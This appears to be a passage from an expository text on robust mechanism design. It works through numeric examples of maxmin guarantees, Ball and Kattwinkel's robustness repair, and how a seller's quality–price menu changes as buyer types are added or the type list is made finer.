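| Selling several goods | The distribution of values for each good | A separate price for each good | Yes, if no buyer's value exactly equals a price |
| Paying a worker | Some of the actions open to the worker | A constant share of output | Yes |
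| Paying a worker who searches among projects | One available project | No pay below a threshold output | No |

In the first row, the worst case is that half the buyers value the good at zero and half value it at exactly the median. A seller who charges the median earns half that price on average. If the true median is a cent lower, she might sell nothing. The search contract fails in the same way because it lets the employer keep the whole expected surplus from the known project. If the project costs the worker slightly more than the employer thinks, the worker doesn't start it.

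The condition on separate prices matters for the earlier example of two goods, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. Selling each good at a price of 1 earns 2 per buyer, but only 1 if the lower value is really 0.99.

What the seller knows about buyers can be enough to determine whether a guarantee passes, whichever mechanism she chooses. Ball and Kattwinkel call a candidate set rich if any nearby distribution can be turned into a member of the set by changing the types of a small share of buyers. For example, suppose every buyer values a good at 0.49. If the set requires an average value of 0.5, raising about 2% of buyers to a value of 1 is enough. If it requires a median of 0.5, half the buyers' values must change. When the candidate set is rich, every mechanism's guarantee passes, because changing a small share of buyers can't change expected profit by much. Sets defined by averages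 are usually rich, as are sets of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a known one.

Ball and Kattwinkel also warn against calling simple mechanisms robust just because they solve some maxmin problem. Any mechanism that is best for some prior is also maxmin optimal for some candidate set. For one good worth 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the best price is 2. This price is also maxmin optimal for a seller who knows only that at least two thirds of buyers value the good at 2 or more. The price guarantees her 1.33, but she could earn nothing if those buyers value the good at 1.99 instead.

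### Repairing the guarantee

The simplest repair is to discount the efficient menu. If the seller thinks each type on her list might be too high by up to 0.01, she can cut prices by 0.01 per unit of quality, to 0.99, 2.98 and 5.97. Types 1, 2 and 3 still buy the products meant for them, and types 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99 buy the same three products. Her profits on these products are 0.49, 0.98 and 1.47.

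Without the discount, she would earn 0, 0.5 and 1 from the three lower types, because types 1.99 and 2.99 would each choose the next product down. Proper robustness also guarantees a profit of 1 if the buyer is not type 1, and this second guarantee is as sensitive to small errors in the types as the first.

The discount only shifts the problem to lower types, since a buyer of type 0.98 still refuses every offer. Ball and Kattwinkel instead recommend expanding the candidate set to include every distribution within some distance of it, such as an average error of 0.01 in buyers' types, and then solving the maxmin problem again. Nature can then lower every buyer's type by 0.01, or a tenth of buyers' types by 0.1. The new guarantee always passes the robustness test, and it changes smoothly with the size of the error allowed.

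In the running example, the efficient menu guarantees no profit against an average error of 0.01, or of any other size. A single product of quality 0.9 at a price of 0.81 guarantees about 0.36 against an average error of 0.01, because it earns 0.405 from every buyer of type 0.9 or above and at most a tenth of buyers can be below that.

The best menu for this enlarged set uses the earlier solution for a seller who knows the average type, which is now 0.99. The seller's profit rises linearly with the buyer's type, from zero at a type of about 0.88 to 0.46 at type 1. Products in this range have qualities between 0 and 1, and quality 1 sells for about 0.96. The seller can keep the usual qualities above 1 if it also cuts their prices by 0.04. This menu guarantees a profit of 0.42 against an average error of 0.01. If the average error is at most 0.001, the best guarantee is about 0.47.

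Ball and Kattwinkel work out this repair for the regret-minimising seller whose buyers have values between 0.5 and 1. The original solution limits regret to 0.35, but a buyer whose value is just below 0.5 never buys, so regret jumps to 0.5. If the seller allows for an average error of 0.0053 or more, she keeps the same random prices above 0.5 but replaces the 31% chance of charging exactly 0.5 with random prices between about 0.43 and 0.5. Her largest regret from buyers with values between 0.5 and 1 rises to 0.36, and her regret from a buyer just below 0.5 falls to nearly the same level.

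The repair also answers the objection that the maxmin criterion gives far-fetched distributions as much weight as plausible ones. Ball and Kattwinkel show that when the original candidate set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the repaired mechanism also solves a problem in which the seller considers every possible distribution. For each distribution, a penalty proportional to its distance from the original set is added to her expected payoff, and she maximizes the lowest total. A distribution far outside the set therefore matters only if her expected payoff under it is very low.

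### Adding a type to the list

Suppose the seller adds buyers of type 0.1, who barely value quality, to her list. Under proper robustness, she offers them quality 0.1 at a price of 0.01. Type 1 could gain 0.09 by buying this product, so the seller has to charge 0.09 less for quality 1 and for the higher qualities. The qualities for types 1, 2 and 3 don't change. The next table shows how this and other additions affect the properly robust menu.

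| Type added | Prices of qualities 1, 2, 3 | Profits from types 1, 2, 3 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 6 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91, 2.91, 5.91 | 0.41, 0.91, 1.41 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 2.75, 5.75 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.75, 5.75 | 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 |

Adding type 0.1 to the list divides the seller's guarantee by a hundred but lowers her profit on each other buyer by only 0.09. Serving a type 0.1 buyer earns her 0.005, so she would do better to ignore these buyers unless they are at least 18 times as common as all other buyers combined. A maxmin seller serves them anyway, because otherwise her guarantee would be zero.

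The two-step rule reacts more strongly. Suppose the seller's best guess is that all the types on her list are equally common. With types 1, 2 and 3, the rule gives them qualities 1, 1 and 3. When she adds type 0.1, the guarantee requires a profit of only 0.005 from each type, which is too low to keep type 1's quality at 1. The rule then gives types 0.1, 1, 2 and 3 qualities of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 3, so type 1's quality falls to a tenth of what it was. A seller who uses the two-step rule therefore has to think much harder about whether type 0.1 belongs on the list.

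### Making the list finer

Adding type 1.5 leaves the guarantee alone but lowers the profits from types 2 and 3, because each step up the menu is now smaller. If the types are evenly spaced with a gap of d, the k-th type above the lowest is θₖ = θ₁ + kd. The price rises by θₖ × d from the previous product to this type's efficient quality, and the cost rises by

(θₖ² − θₖ₋₁²)/2 = θₖ × d − d²/2.

So each step adds d²/2 to profit, and the seller earns θ₁²/2 + kd²/2 from the k-th type. When the gap is smaller, she needs more steps to reach a given type, but each step adds much less. The table shows the effect of making the list from 1 to 3 finer.

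| Gap between types | Number of types | Profit from type 2 | Profit from type 3 | Type 3's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 0.505 | 0.51 | 3.99 |

As the gap shrinks, the efficient menu approaches one that sells every quality at its cost plus 0.5. The seller then earns little more than the guarantee from any buyer, and buyers keep the rest of the surplus.

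Proper robustness still selects this menu for every finite list, even though the alternatives become more attractive as the gap between types shrinks. With a gap of 0.1, the seller could instead offer quality 1 to all types up to 2 and efficient qualities to the types above. She would lose at most 0.05 on any of the ten types from 1.1 to 2 and gain 0.55 on each of the ten types above 2. With a gap of 0.01, she would lose at most 0.005 on any type and gain 0.505 on each type above 2, but leximin rejects the change in both cases.

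### When types fill an interval

If types can take any value from θ₁ upwards, the losses disappear. The efficient menu then earns θ₁²/2 from every type. When θ₁ is 1, it is dominated by the earlier menu, which offers type θ quality (θ + 1)/2. The menus just described, which hold quality at θ₁ up to a cutoff x and then jump to the efficient quality, also dominate the efficient menu.

With such a menu, the seller still earns θ₁²/2 from each type up to x, because she sells them all the basic product at type θ₁'s value. A type above x creates the same surplus as before, but its rent is θ₁(x − θ₁) + (θ² − x²)/2 instead of (θ² − θ₁²)/2. The rent falls by

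(x² − θ₁²)/2 − θ₁(x − θ₁) = (x − θ₁)²/2,

and the seller keeps the difference. With θ₁ = 1 and x = 2, she earns 1 instead of 0.5 from every type above 2 and loses nothing on the others.

Every robust menu is at least as profitable as the efficient menu in this setting, because a robust menu by definition earns at least θ₁²/2 from every type and the efficient menu never earns more than that. Selling only the basic product is exactly as profitable as the efficient menu, just as buying 3 units from every supplier matched efficient buying in the procurement example. Pavan points out that infinitely many other procurement schedules reach the same guarantee. When the buyer is sure of the good's value, none of these schedules leaves any supplier more rent than the efficient schedule does.

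Kambhampati compares the continuous procurement model of Mishra and colleagues with the finite model, and notes that proper robustness selects the efficient rule, while the two-step rule distorts intermediate types. That contrast relies on a finite list of types. A finite list of beliefs can't give every type in an interval positive probability, so the definition of proper robustness would need to change. The closest substitute would require the beliefs together to give every part of the interval positive probability. But then some belief would give positive probability to types above x, and the seller would prefer the menu with the cutoff.

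Mishra and Patil show that the efficient mechanism in monopoly regulation is dominated if the regulator favours consumers over the firm even slightly. They also show that every undominated mechanism with a mild continuity property is optimal for some prior.

The corresponding results for a single indivisible good are less sensitive to these errors. Börgers and colleagues found that some posted prices, including one equal to the lowest value, are undominated when values fill an interval. In auctions, competition between bidders limits how far the seller's revenue falls as the list becomes finer. When two bidders have values of 3 and 2, the revenue from Kambhampati's auction falls from 2.5 towards the second-highest value, 2, rather than the lowest possible value.

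A seller who chooses her product's quality can do better with a list of types that is too coarse. Suppose types fill the interval from 1 to 3, but she offers only qualities 1, 2 and 3, at prices 1, 3 and 6. Types below 2 buy quality 1, types from 2 up to 3 buy quality 2, and type 3 buys quality 3. She earns 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per buyer from these groups, always at least the 0.5 she would earn by offering every type its efficient quality.

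But there are many coarse lists, and none is best for every type. A list with only types 1 and 3 leads to products of quality 1 and 3 at prices of 1 and 7, which earn 2.5 from type 3 and 0.5 from every other type. The menu for a list with types 0.5 apart earns more than the three-product menu from types between 1.5 and 2, and less from types above 2.5. If types really fill an interval, a seller who picks one of these lists is choosing which types to earn more from, with no information about buyers to guide her.
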